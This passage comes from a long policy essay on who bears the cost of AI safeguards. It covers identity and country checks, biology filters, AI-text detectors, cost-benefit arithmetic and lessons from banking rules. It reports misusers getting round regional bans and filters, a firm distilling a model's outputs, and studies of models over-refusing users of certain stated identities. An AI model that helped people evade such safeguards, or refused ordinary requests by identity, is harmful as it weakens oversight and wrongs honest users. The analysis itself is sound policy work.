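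OpenAI and Anthropic both subsidise some smaller defenders. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, critical-infrastructure organisations and volunteers who maintain open-source software. TechRepublic reports a $1 billion commitment in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million in credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller ones, according to Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026). That would fund 150 awards of $100,000, and the US has about 90,000 local governments.

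### Defenders in poorer countries

Neither company's guide to its security programme lists the eligible countries. OpenAI warns that it can't approve people in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. Yasser Alenezi, a user in Saudi Arabia, tried about ten times to verify with an ID card and a passport, and wondered in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* whether the region was the problem. Saudi Arabia is on OpenAI's general list of supported countries. Another user in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android but got through on an iPhone, so the cause may have been technical.

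In October Anthropic said it might turn down an organisation because of its work, its identity, the laws where it operates, or the risk that someone diverts the technology or a government compels access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest company can do little about its country's laws, so this test can exclude it for something it doesn't control, as the ownership rule does with Chinese subsidiaries. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations at home and abroad eligible for Specialized Access, which gives the government some influence over which foreign defenders get the strongest tools.

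The publicly named members come mostly from rich countries. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* lists the European companies Deutsche Telekom, BBVA, Telefónica, Sophos and Scalable Capital in OpenAI's programme. But the article was written for European companies, and firms have their own reasons for announcing that they have joined, as the testing company BreachLock did when Anthropic accepted it in July. These names aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has turned down a bank in Ghana or a hospital in Bolivia, or whether any such organisation has applied.

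Under the written rules, a Ghanaian bank could apply for Defense Access with its business registration details, secure logins and a description of its security work. This access would cover analysing malware and responding to a break-in. If the bank wanted outsiders to test its systems by attacking them, and no local firm had Red Team Access, it could pay foreign prices to hire a foreign firm that did. That firm would need Anthropic's separate approval to work for clients.

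Defenders in poorer countries are therefore formally eligible for Anthropic's programme, but they probably find it harder to produce the evidence. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Some of the accepted proofs are international, such as membership of FIRST, a global association of incident-response teams with members in more than 100 countries. A firm in a country whose company register isn't online can upload documents instead, but someone at Anthropic then has to judge whether they are genuine.

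### Biologists need an institution

OpenAI's biology programmes are harder to join than its security ones, and none of them is open to scientists working alone. GPT-Rosalind, its model family for life-science research, was open only to US organisations when it launched in April 2026, according to AI Directory. In June, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

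Access still differs between countries. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan that lets a single lab at a US university apply even if the university has no Enterprise agreement. A lab elsewhere, such as in Nigeria or Portugal, needs an organisation with an Enterprise or Business agreement. Membership also has two levels, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while only a limited set of organisations with Research approval can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

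For biology work on its general models, OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have internal safeguards. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats. Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse and cover third parties' losses if someone breaks the terms. A university or drug company probably has most of these safeguards already. A start-up with two founders could name one of them as the monitor, but that probably wouldn't deter the other.

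Small teams have a few other routes. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use to academic, nonprofit and smaller commercial teams working on pandemic preparedness. Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease grants, which closed in August, that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. As an example of existing use, it cited a small nonprofit that studies ultra-rare genetic disorders.

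The restrictions matter even when the subscription is free. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world but kept biology and chemistry researchers on its Opus models, because Fable still blocked their professional questions. Physicists on the same plan did not face this limit. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was developing with the US government.

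### Language and stated identity

Safeguards could also make more errors for some groups than others if they react to how people write or who they say they are. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this by placing short invented biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused very few questions in either case.

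*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when users described themselves as younger, female or Asian American.

Both studies measured refusals that models learned in training. The filters on Fable 5 are separate classifiers and may behave differently. The models in both studies are also several generations old. The findings are a good reason to test current filters for the same problem, but weak evidence that those filters have it.

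Evidence about languages is harder to interpret because researchers have concentrated on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that even widely spoken languages other than English had been little studied. A filter trained mainly on English examples could block more harmless questions in Hindi than in English, or fewer. Testers could find out by asking a model the same harmless medical questions in several languages and counting how often they trigger the filter. That would be much easier than testing an identity check, because Fable 5 shows users when it has switched to a weaker model.

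### The case for keeping access narrow

Vetting reduces the number of people who misuse a tool but can't reduce it to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 20,000 wants to do serious harm and that vetting catches nine out of ten of them. A programme that considers 2,000 applicants has about a 1% chance of admitting such a person. With 200,000 applicants, it would admit one on average. The benefits grow with the number of people admitted, so wider access can still be worthwhile unless a single misuser could cause a catastrophe.

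In biology, the fear is that a state weapons laboratory could present itself as an ordinary research institute with real staff and publications. Anthropic, arguing for caution, cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A company can ask its own government about a domestic applicant, but it may have no one to ask about a foreign one, or only a government with an interest in the answer.

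Someone who steals a vetted account gets its loosened filters without being vetted, which is a good reason for OpenAI to require hardware keys and for Anthropic to limit Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation. Some of the rules that burden small applicants most, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, address this risk rather than the applicant's own honesty.

The argument for narrow access is weaker in security than in biology. Attackers already have other models and their own skills, and a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, so keeping a hospital's security team out makes the hospital easier to attack. Biology has no equivalent of a quick software patch, since a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. It therefore makes sense for biology programmes to admit fewer people than security ones. But this reasoning supports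 limits based on what applicants can prove about their labs, and doesn't explain why a lab at a small American college can apply for GPT-Rosalind on its own when an equally well-run lab in Lisbon can't.

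## Do the safeguards prevent enough misuse to justify the burden?

A well-run lab loses staff time if it is denied access to an AI model for biologists, while admitting a disguised weapons programme could kill a great many people. To judge a safeguard, we have to compare how severe and how likely each of these harms is. Companies and universities seldom publish such a comparison, but the arithmetic is simple and shows which unknown numbers matter most.

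### Counting both kinds of error

For each group of people, the cost of running a safeguard is:

cost = (honest users × false-positive rate × cost of a wrong flag) + (misusers × miss rate × harm each one does)

The miss rate is the share of misusers whom the safeguard fails to stop. The total cost is the sum across groups. Without the safeguard, nobody is wrongly flagged and every misuser gets through, so the total cost is the number of misusers times the harm each one does. The safeguard is worth running if it lowers the total cost.

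The second half of the formula counts the harm that a group's misusers do, which mostly falls on other people. The formula also applies to rules that exclude a whole country. The false-positive rate for honest people there is close to 100%, even though nobody has misjudged any of them.

### A student essay

The university with 10,000 essays is again the example, and all the figures are invented. AI wrote a tenth of the essays, and the detector catches 80% of those. It wrongly flags 1% of honest first-language writers and 5% of honest second-language writers. Suppose an undetected AI essay does one point of harm, because its author gets an undeserved mark and learns little. A wrong flag does 20 points, because an honest student spends weeks defending the work and may lose credit for the module.

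| Invented figures | First-language writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest essays | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Wrong flags | 72 | 90 |
| Harm from wrong flags | 1,440 | 1,800 |
| Harm from missed AI essays | 160 | 40 |
| Total with the detector | 1,600 | 1,840 |
| Total without it | 800 | 200 |

The detector raises the total harm from 1,000 points to 3,440, so it isn't worth using even if the division of harm between the groups is ignored. It catches 800 essays but wrongly flags 162, so it reduces total harm only if a wrong flag does less than about five times the harm of an undetected essay.

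Either of two changes would reverse the result. If staff treated a flag as a reason to talk to the student, and an honest student lost two points from the conversation instead of 20, the total would fall to 524. If the university instead used a detector with the error rates that Pangram reports for itself, 0.01% in general and 0.03% for English learners, and it still caught 80% of AI essays, it would wrongly flag about one student and the total would be about 225. The example is therefore an argument against punishing students based on an inaccurate detector, but not against every use of detectors.

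### A request about dangerous biology

These figures are invented too. Suppose a million honest people a year ask an AI model biology questions close to dangerous topics. Of these, 800,000 belong to institutions with vetted access, and a filter blocks 5% of them. The other 200,000 work alone or in small labs, and the filter blocks 30% of them. Each blocked person loses ten hours finding the answer elsewhere. Ten other people want to start an epidemic, and with the model's help each would have a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The filter stops eight of the ten.

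The filter blocks 100,000 honest users, who lose a million hours in total. It also cuts the expected number of deaths from 1,000 to 200, so honest users lose 1,250 hours for each life saved. Someone who dies at 40 loses roughly 350,000 hours of life, so the lives saved easily justify the burden.

Nearly all of the biology filter's blocks are mistakes, 100,000 out of 100,008, while only 17% of the flags on essays were wrong. The filter is still defensible because a missed misuser could do vastly more harm than a blocked question does. Some errors are also easier to correct than others. A blocked biologist can look up the answer, and a university that misses a cheat can still test that student in an exam, but nobody can undo an epidemic.

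The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If each misuser's chance of success were one in ten million, the filter would save an expected 0.8 lives and take up a million hours, which would not be worth it. Blocking research can also lead to deaths. If the filter delayed a vaccine by a year, the harm would be much greater than the hours lost.

Even a filter that passes this test may place an unjustified share of the burden on one group. In the example, people without vetted access are a fifth of the honest users but bear 60% of the burden. If the company could block these users half as often without helping any more misusers, the danger of epidemics would not justify refusing to do so.

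### What the companies caught in 2026

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic 2025). Part of the increase may come from a change in counting, since the earlier page mentions only breaches of the usage policy, while the later one also includes the terms of service and the regional rules.

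The total measures how much Anthropic enforces its rules, not how much harm it prevents. A single operator can run thousands of accounts, and the company doesn't break the closures down by reason or country. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had closed for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It chose cases with enough detail to examine, so it closed more than 832 for this reason, but the closures it has tied to serious attacks number in the hundreds rather than the millions.

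Owners of closed accounts filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 closures, or 10.6% of those appealed. In the previous half-year it reversed about 3.3%, according to company figures reproduced by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts. The rate may have risen because Anthropic closed more accounts by mistake or because it reviewed appeals more generously. The 42,000 is probably a minimum for wrongful closures, since many honest people don't appeal. If only one in ten people whose accounts were wrongly closed appealed, and all of them succeeded, the true number would be 420,000, or just under 4% of all closures.

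Comparing uploaded files with a list of known child abuse images catches serious misuse and puts little burden on honest people. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse, and most came from this matching. It rarely flags an innocent picture and doesn't depend on the user's nationality, documents or English.

Some evidence also supports filters on dangerous topics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher in an unsupported region who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers. The filter spoiled the results, and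 Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a rival American model because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably detect intent in such work, and that the most capable biology tools should go only to vetted users.

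OpenAI's October report covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company closed. It rated their impact 5 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. Few earlier campaigns had rated above 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The Russian group controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America. It also released a fake recording in which a water-company employee claimed that the Bolivian government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

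OpenAI doesn't serve Russia, but the operators had disguised their location (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and much of the centre's output was original research by local staff. OpenAI thinks the staff did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Closing the accounts therefore took away a convenience, and OpenAI did it after the campaign had reached the public. Exposing the research centre may have done more good, since journalists can now distrust it whichever tools its owners use.

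These reports come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms it accuses. The cases are also a skewed sample, because they leave out people who gave up when they met a safeguard and people who got past it unnoticed. Without knowing the size of both groups, nobody can calculate the miss rate in the formula.

### Did identity and country checks reduce abuse?

Published cases can make country rules look weaker than they are, because they leave out the people the rules stopped from signing up. All five of Anthropic's biology cases involved people who got round the rules. Two linked units of Iran's security apparatus, which ran 16 Claude accounts, also got round them, as did a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets.

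In two of the biology cases, researchers redesigned toxins in ways that could lead to painkillers or poisons. The filter allowed most of this work by design, but Anthropic closed the accounts for breaking the regional rules. A country rule thus gives a company a simple reason to act when it can't establish what the work is for, but it also gives the company the same reason to close the account of a schoolteacher planning lessons in a restricted country.

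A fairer test would compare rates of serious misuse per user in Yemen, Myanmar and Afghanistan, which OpenAI serves and Anthropic doesn't. If country rules prevent much abuse, OpenAI should find a higher rate there than Anthropic finds among people who evade its rule. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the companies publish selected cases rather than rates by country.

There is even less evidence on identity checks. Anthropic closes suspicious accounts that fail one, but doesn't say how many of the owners were misusing Claude and how many just lacked an accepted document. Phone and payment checks have not stopped well-funded groups. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to copy Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed them, the traffic quickly moved to a second set.

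The closest measured effect comes from online advertising. Taiwan and Singapore require Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to verify advertisers' identities. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation (Carrier Management, 2025), verification immediately cut scam ads there by as much as 29% in Meta's tests. But Meta's system then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, and its staff noted that the harm would move there too.

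Taiwan's government reports much larger falls over a year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for ads that impersonate someone. It had also introduced fines, its own scanning software and a website for reporting fraud, so the falls can't all be due to verification. A reporter's experiment in Taipei Times (2025) shows how easily such ads can move elsewhere. Meta wouldn't let an unverified advertiser target Taiwan or Singapore with a test scam ad, but it offered the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil as targets.

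An identity check at one AI company probably has a weaker effect than a national rule on advertisers. A scammer targeting people in Taiwan has to reach them there, but can use any company's model to write a persuasive message. The check would prevent more abuse if most AI companies had one, or if that company's model could do something dangerous that others couldn't.

### Where blocked people go

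Some misusers switch to another AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a group whose operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before to an influence campaign that Anthropic exposed. The operators behind one of Anthropic's biology cases regained access within days of losing their accounts. They also set up their service to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

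Closing accounts doesn't stop people who run models on their own machines. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could end the consultant's use of Claude but couldn't stop the surveillance.

A safeguard's benefit in the formula falls when the people it blocks can switch to another supplier. If nine in ten of the people stopped by the hypothetical biology filter could get equally good help elsewhere, the filter would save 80 expected lives instead of 800, which would still justify a million lost hours. A filter is worth more on the most capable model than on one that anybody can match with a download. Cheating students can also get around detectors, since Karr and colleagues found that software for disguising AI text hid nearly all of it.

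Honest people also switch suppliers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and releases its model's files for anyone to download. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, none of which OpenAI, Google or Anthropic serves. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

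Exclusion by American companies only partly explains DeepSeek's growth, because it is also growing quickly in African countries that those companies serve. It is free, and in many places it is the default chatbot on Huawei and other Chinese phones. DeepSeek can still see and block what people do with its hosted chatbot. Only people who download the model avoid the company's checks altogether.

The substitute reduces the burden of exclusion on honest people, but it has its own risks. Anthropic alleges that when some customers used certain programming tools, DeepSeek secretly forwarded their requests to Claude and kept the answers to train its own models. If so, a programmer in Minsk who chose DeepSeek because Claude was closed to Belarus might have received Claude's answers anyway, and two companies would have handled the programmer's data instead of one.

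AI use remains much lower in poorer countries. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, including 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South (reported in IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026, in Chinese). The share was 33.0% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. In the first quarter, it was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South (Microsoft, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 2026).

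The gap between North and South grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, though the North's rate stayed about 1.8 times the South's. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The estimates don't show how much of the gap comes from safeguards, and income, internet access and language probably matter far more.

### Who pays when misuse gets through

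The table gives some of the people harmed in the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

| Misuse | People harmed |
|---|---|
| Fake dating apps with AI personas | At least 25,000 people in two weeks, with the apps aimed at users in the US |
| Russian espionage | Officials and drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and more than 300,000 people in a North African identity database |
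| Iranian state surveillance | By one unit's own claim, 6,388 Iranians profiled in a single year |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Users of about 25 million SIM cards |
| Chinese state surveillance | Petitioners inside China, and Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kong activists abroad |
| Russian propaganda | Readers and schools in Peru, and the public in Ecuador and Bolivia |

Meta's documents cite an estimate that organised scam centres in Southeast Asia cost consumers worldwide $63 billion a year. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly decides to accept high levels of fraudulent Chinese ads* reports that victims of scam ads from China ranged from Taiwanese buyers of bogus health products to American and Canadian investors. AI has made such fraud easier, for example by producing the fake celebrity endorsements seen in Japan, but the $63 billion estimate covers scams of every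 kind, so it doesn't show how much AI adds. The victims of sexual deepfakes are mostly women and girls. Their abusers often use image tools that need no account and that the safeguards of a company like OpenAI don't cover.

The people who bear the burden of a safeguard are often not the people it protects. For example, a Cuban student who loses access to Claude gets very little in return, while an American pensioner may receive one fewer convincing scam message.

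Some people bear the costs of both the safeguards and the misuse. Iranians can't officially use Claude, partly to keep their government from misusing it, yet the security units that profile them gained access anyway. Allowing access from Iran might not help these Iranians, since it would also make access easier for the units. Still, protecting Iranians is a poor argument for a rule that the main threat to them can evade and most of them can't.

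### Least total harm

One way to judge the burden is by total harm, choosing whichever safeguard results in the least, no matter who suffers it. This has the advantage of giving the victims of misuse as much weight as the people whom a safeguard wrongly stops. By this standard, the hypothetical biology filter is justified but the hypothetical essay detector is not.

Counting only the total number of wrong flags ignores how the harm is shared. Suppose the university could replace its detector with one that never wrongly flagged first-language writers but wrongly flagged 100 second-language writers. The new detector would be better by that measure, because wrong flags would fall from 162 to 100, but every false accusation would be made against second-language writers, who make up a fifth of the students. Most people would think those students had a legitimate complaint.

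The approach also needs numbers that nobody has. When a harm is large enough, even a tiny guessed probability can justify almost any burden, and the people who run the safeguard are often the ones guessing.

### A limit on any group's risk

A second position is that no group should face a much higher risk of wrongful treatment than others, even if that would lower the total harm. This explains what is wrong with the replacement detector. But the simplest version, that any disparity makes a safeguard unacceptable, is mistaken. The university could remove the disparity in its original detector by also wrongly flagging 5% of first-language writers. This would raise the number of wrong flags from 162 to 450 without making any second-language writer better off.

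Ratios of error rates can also mislead. By the companies' own figures, Pangram's error rate is about three times as high for English learners as for texts in general, while Turnitin's is nearly equal for first- and second-language writers. But Turnitin's rate is so much higher that a second-language writer is far safer with Pangram, even though someone who objected to every disparity would have to prefer Turnitin.

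The position is more convincing if it limits the risk for the most affected group, with a lower limit for more serious mistakes. A false accusation of cheating damages someone's record and reputation, so even a 1% risk is hard to accept. A blocked biology question is an inconvenience, so a much higher rate can be tolerable if the danger is real and the person has a way to get the filter loosened. A gap between groups is then a reason to look for an easy way to narrow it, but a reason to abandon the safeguard only if the most affected group's risk stays above the limit.

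Rules that exclude whole countries are the hardest to reconcile with any limit on the risk to honest users, because honest residents are almost certain to be refused service. Refusing to sell someone a service wrongs them less than accusing them of cheating, and companies don't usually owe everyone their products. But the wrong grows as AI becomes necessary for ordinary work and study.

### Those who profit should pay

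The third position concerns who bears the burden of a safeguard, rather than whether to have one. Whoever runs a safeguard chooses its threshold, but its errors usually harm other people. According to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, and charges suspected scammers below that level higher rates. This protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans, but leaves the victims of missed scammers to bear the losses.

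According to Meta's documents, verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from advertisers it would have to turn away. Meta estimated that the ads most likely to be scams brought in as much as $7 billion a year. Its spokesman says that the documents give a selective view and that verification is no "silver bullet". Even so, a company that earns money from misuse has a reason to set a high threshold for acting against it.

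An AI company has a different incentive, to close too many accounts, because wrongly closing an honest one loses it a single subscription, while missing a spy risks a scandal. It may still be slow to act against large customers who break its rules. Anthropic, after all, earned some of its 2026 revenue from customers it later found in breach.

Making companies pay only for misuse would therefore add to the burden on honest people. A company liable for every fraud committed with its model would have reason to drop customers in poor countries, who bring in little revenue and are harder to verify. Companies' interests would match the formula only if they also had to pay for wrongful exclusions, for instance through human reviewers or compensation. The principle is also hard to apply to universities, which don't profit when students cheat, although the companies that sell them detectors profit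 from the fear of cheating.

### Does security settle the matter?

Under the formula, harm counts in a safeguard's favour only to the extent that the safeguard reduces it. Preventing severe harm can justify a large burden, as in the hypothetical biology filter, where the danger justified 100,000 mistaken blocks. That example supports the argument, sometimes made by defenders of strict rules, that complaints about inconvenience don't count when lives are at stake. But the argument fails for a safeguard that stops nobody, however terrible the threat.

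Yemen is the most difficult case. Anthropic bars the whole country, but the rocket engineers got in anyway. Claude's other safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic closed their accounts. They had also built simulation software that works without Claude. The ban may have kept out other groups, and it gave Anthropic one more reason to close the accounts it found. But the engineers evaded it. Scrutiny of their requests did hinder them, and Anthropic could apply the same scrutiny just as well to a Yemeni with a legitimate account.

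The June 2026 order against foreigners had the same weakness. Anyone who defends a rule on security grounds should be able to say which misusers it would stop that a check on behaviour would miss. Anthropic can do this for biology, because its filter could not tell a toxin project meant for medicine from one meant for a weapon, and knowing who was asking would have helped. That is a reason to vet the Yemeni toxin researcher, but not to deny a Yemeni student help with an essay.

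## What would reduce the disparity, and at what price?

Banks have faced cases like the Yemeni student's for decades. Governments require them to identify their customers so that criminals can't move money unnoticed, but the same checks turn away honest people who lack a passport or proof of address. In 2025 the organisation behind the international rules changed them for this reason. What happened next helps show which remedies might work for AI safeguards.

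### What happened when the rules for banks changed

That organisation is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards against money laundering and terrorist financing cover more than 200 countries and territories. Many banks refused whole categories of customers instead of assessing each person, because accepting a criminal risked a heavy fine and rejecting a refugee meant losing only a small account. *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance* (2025), an article by CGAP, a research group that promotes financial services for poor people, lists refugees, asylum seekers, people on low incomes and nonprofit organisations among those who suffered. FATF's president at the time said most excluded people were not a higher risk and were kept out by cost or missing documents.

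In February 2025 FATF revised its first recommendation to require that checks be proportionate to the risk (FATF 2025). Countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, and supervisors must look out for banks that do more than the risk calls for. According to CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, the guidance that followed in June says that if two measures reduce the risk equally well, the less burdensome one is usually the right choice. By that test, an AI company should keep a country ban only if no narrower measure would stop the same misuse.

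FATF also collected examples of narrower measures. Sweden's migration agency confirms asylum seekers' identities online so that they can open bank accounts. Singapore's banks offer limited accounts to higher-risk people, such as those convicted of serious financial crime, and monitor them more closely. Dutch banks agreed to distinguish between low-, neutral- and high-risk customers with links to countries on an EU risk list, instead of treating all of them as suspect.

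So far the reform has mostly produced more rules. In June 2026 FATF (2026) added an exemption for humanitarian aid to its recommendation on terrorism sanctions, and gave observer status to a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies. In September the EU's anti-money-laundering authority finished draft standards for simplified checks (AMLA, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, 2026). *FATF's Progress Under President Elisa de Anda Madrazo* (2026), an assessment by GCFFC, a coalition against financial crime, supports the direction of the reform but says the task now is to turn it into measurable change.

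Nobody knows yet how many people have gained an account since the reform. Microfinance Gateway's *Global Findex Database* puts the number of adults without one at 1.3 billion, but its interviews took place in 2024, before the reform. The effect will be limited because lack of money is the main barrier for most of these adults, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025).

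Institutions may also not use simpler checks even when they are allowed to. CGAP reports that large banks ignore an existing exemption for international transfers under 1,000 dollars or euros because countries apply it in different ways. FATF accepted in 2009 that giving more people access to financial services and fighting crime support each other, but it didn't explicitly require simpler checks until 2025.

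The United States has since moved the other way. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a May order telling regulators to consider the risks of consular identity cards, which governments issue to their citizens abroad. In November the US Treasury proposed that banks stop accepting individual taxpayer numbers, which many immigrants have, in place of Social Security numbers when identifying the owners of business customers. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask those owners about immigration status when other risk factors justify it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). A remedy that depends on regulators' goodwill can therefore disappear within a year or two.

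### A cap on wrong flags

For AI-text detectors, the simplest remedy is the cap on false-positive rates that Jabarian and Imas used to compare products. The cap protects second-language writers only if the university applies it to the rate for their essays, not to the average for all students.

A university can test how often a detector wrongly flags non-native English speakers by using essays it already holds. Work from before November 2022 was almost certainly written by humans, and admission records show which students had to pass an English test. By the rule of three, 600 essays by such students with no wrong flags would put the rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1%. A study that HEPI cites found no false positives among 160 student assignments, but a sample that small can't exclude a rate of nearly 2%. The test would take some staff time, and it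 would need a privacy review because it involves sending old student work to an outside company.

A cap on wrong flags lets more cheating go undetected. Suppose the invented university, with its 10,000 essays, raised the threshold until its detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest first-language writers and 0.5% of honest second-language writers. Suppose the detector then caught 600 of the 1,000 AI-written essays instead of 800. Wrong flags would fall from 162 to 16. With the earlier weights of 20 points for a false accusation and one for a missed essay, the cap would remove about 2,900 points of harm to honest students and add 200 points from missed cheating.

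Reducing the disparity may involve a smaller trade-off with a good detector. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that, among commercial tools, GPTZero missed 0–2% of undisguised AI text, Pangram missed 2–4%, and Originality.ai missed 10–40%.

A university would do better to set one threshold for all students, set to protect the group that is wrongly flagged most often, than to set a more lenient one only for second-language writers. A separate threshold would require the university to label students by language, and it would help a cheat with the right label as much as an honest student.

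Vendors could help by publishing error rates and sample sizes for second-language writers, broken down by text length. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular audits with public results. In the HEPI article, Anh Do, who runs an education-technology company, wants universities to publish the error rate they assume and apply it to their own number of submissions and share of international students. Vendors would bear most of the cost, and cheats would learn little they could use. Publishing error rates would not by itself prevent any accusations, but it would let universities choose the safer product.

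### What staff do with a flag

Universities can also decide that a score alone never justifies a penalty, as Michigan State and Turnitin already say. A flag then leads to a conversation, and the university decides the case based on the student's drafts and explanations.

Teachers would need about 480 hours, or three months of one person's work, to hold a half-hour conversation about each of the invented university's 962 flags. Some cheats would also go unpunished, as some probably did at Washington State. That is the right result if the university must prove its case, but it reduces deterrence.

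Drafts are useful evidence but not decisive, since programs can type finished text into a document at human speed and leave a convincing edit history. Drafts are more useful for clearing honest students than for catching dishonest ones, so a missing history shouldn't count against a student.

An interview can bring back the disparity, because it tests spoken English along with authorship. The ombudsman's cases suggest some easy precautions, such as sharing the evidence beforehand, holding the interview soon after submission, and asking how the student worked as well as what they know. Staff could also let a student with weak spoken English answer partly in writing.

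### Assessment that needs no detector

Supervised exams eliminate false positives from detectors and prevent more cheating than detectors do, but they take more time. A 20-minute oral exam on each of the 10,000 essays would take about 3,300 hours, seven times as long as the conversations about flagged essays.

Holding orals on a random one in ten essays would cut that to about 330 hours, and a student who used AI for ten essays would have a 65% chance of facing at least one oral. Because selection would not depend on writing style, second-language writers would face no more suspicion than others. But a well-prepared cheat can still talk about an essay that AI wrote.

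Exams also disadvantage second-language writers, many of whom write more slowly and make more mistakes under time pressure. Extra time, a bilingual dictionary, or marking content separately from language reduces this problem. Without such measures, a university that replaces essays with exams trades a small risk of false accusation for lower marks across a whole group.

Changing the rules on AI help might do more for second-language writers than a better detector would, since nearly all of GPTZero's flags on international applicants in the admissions study were probably correct. A course that doesn't assess English could let students use AI to help with their language if they declare it and can defend the content in person. The drawback is that students who used AI for more than that could deny it, so this makes sense mainly for courses that also have supervised assessment.

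### What the US identity guidelines require

The most detailed public standard for identity checks comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers risk assessment and complaints, and a companion volume by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) sets out how to check a person's identity. The guidelines are mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for private companies. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

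| Measure | Status | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A complaints process that people can find and track | Required | Anyone who fails a check |
| Staff who can overrule an automated decision on a complaint | Required | Honest people whom the software rejects |
| A written procedure for errors and exceptions | Required | People with unusual documents |
| Published test results for face matching across demographic groups | Required | Groups with higher error rates |
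| A trained "trusted referee" who decides difficult cases | Recommended | People who can't get the usual documents |
| Someone who vouches for the applicant | Recommended, required for under-18s | Refugees, homeless people, disaster victims |
| More than one way to match a person to a document | Recommended | People without a good camera, or whose face has changed |

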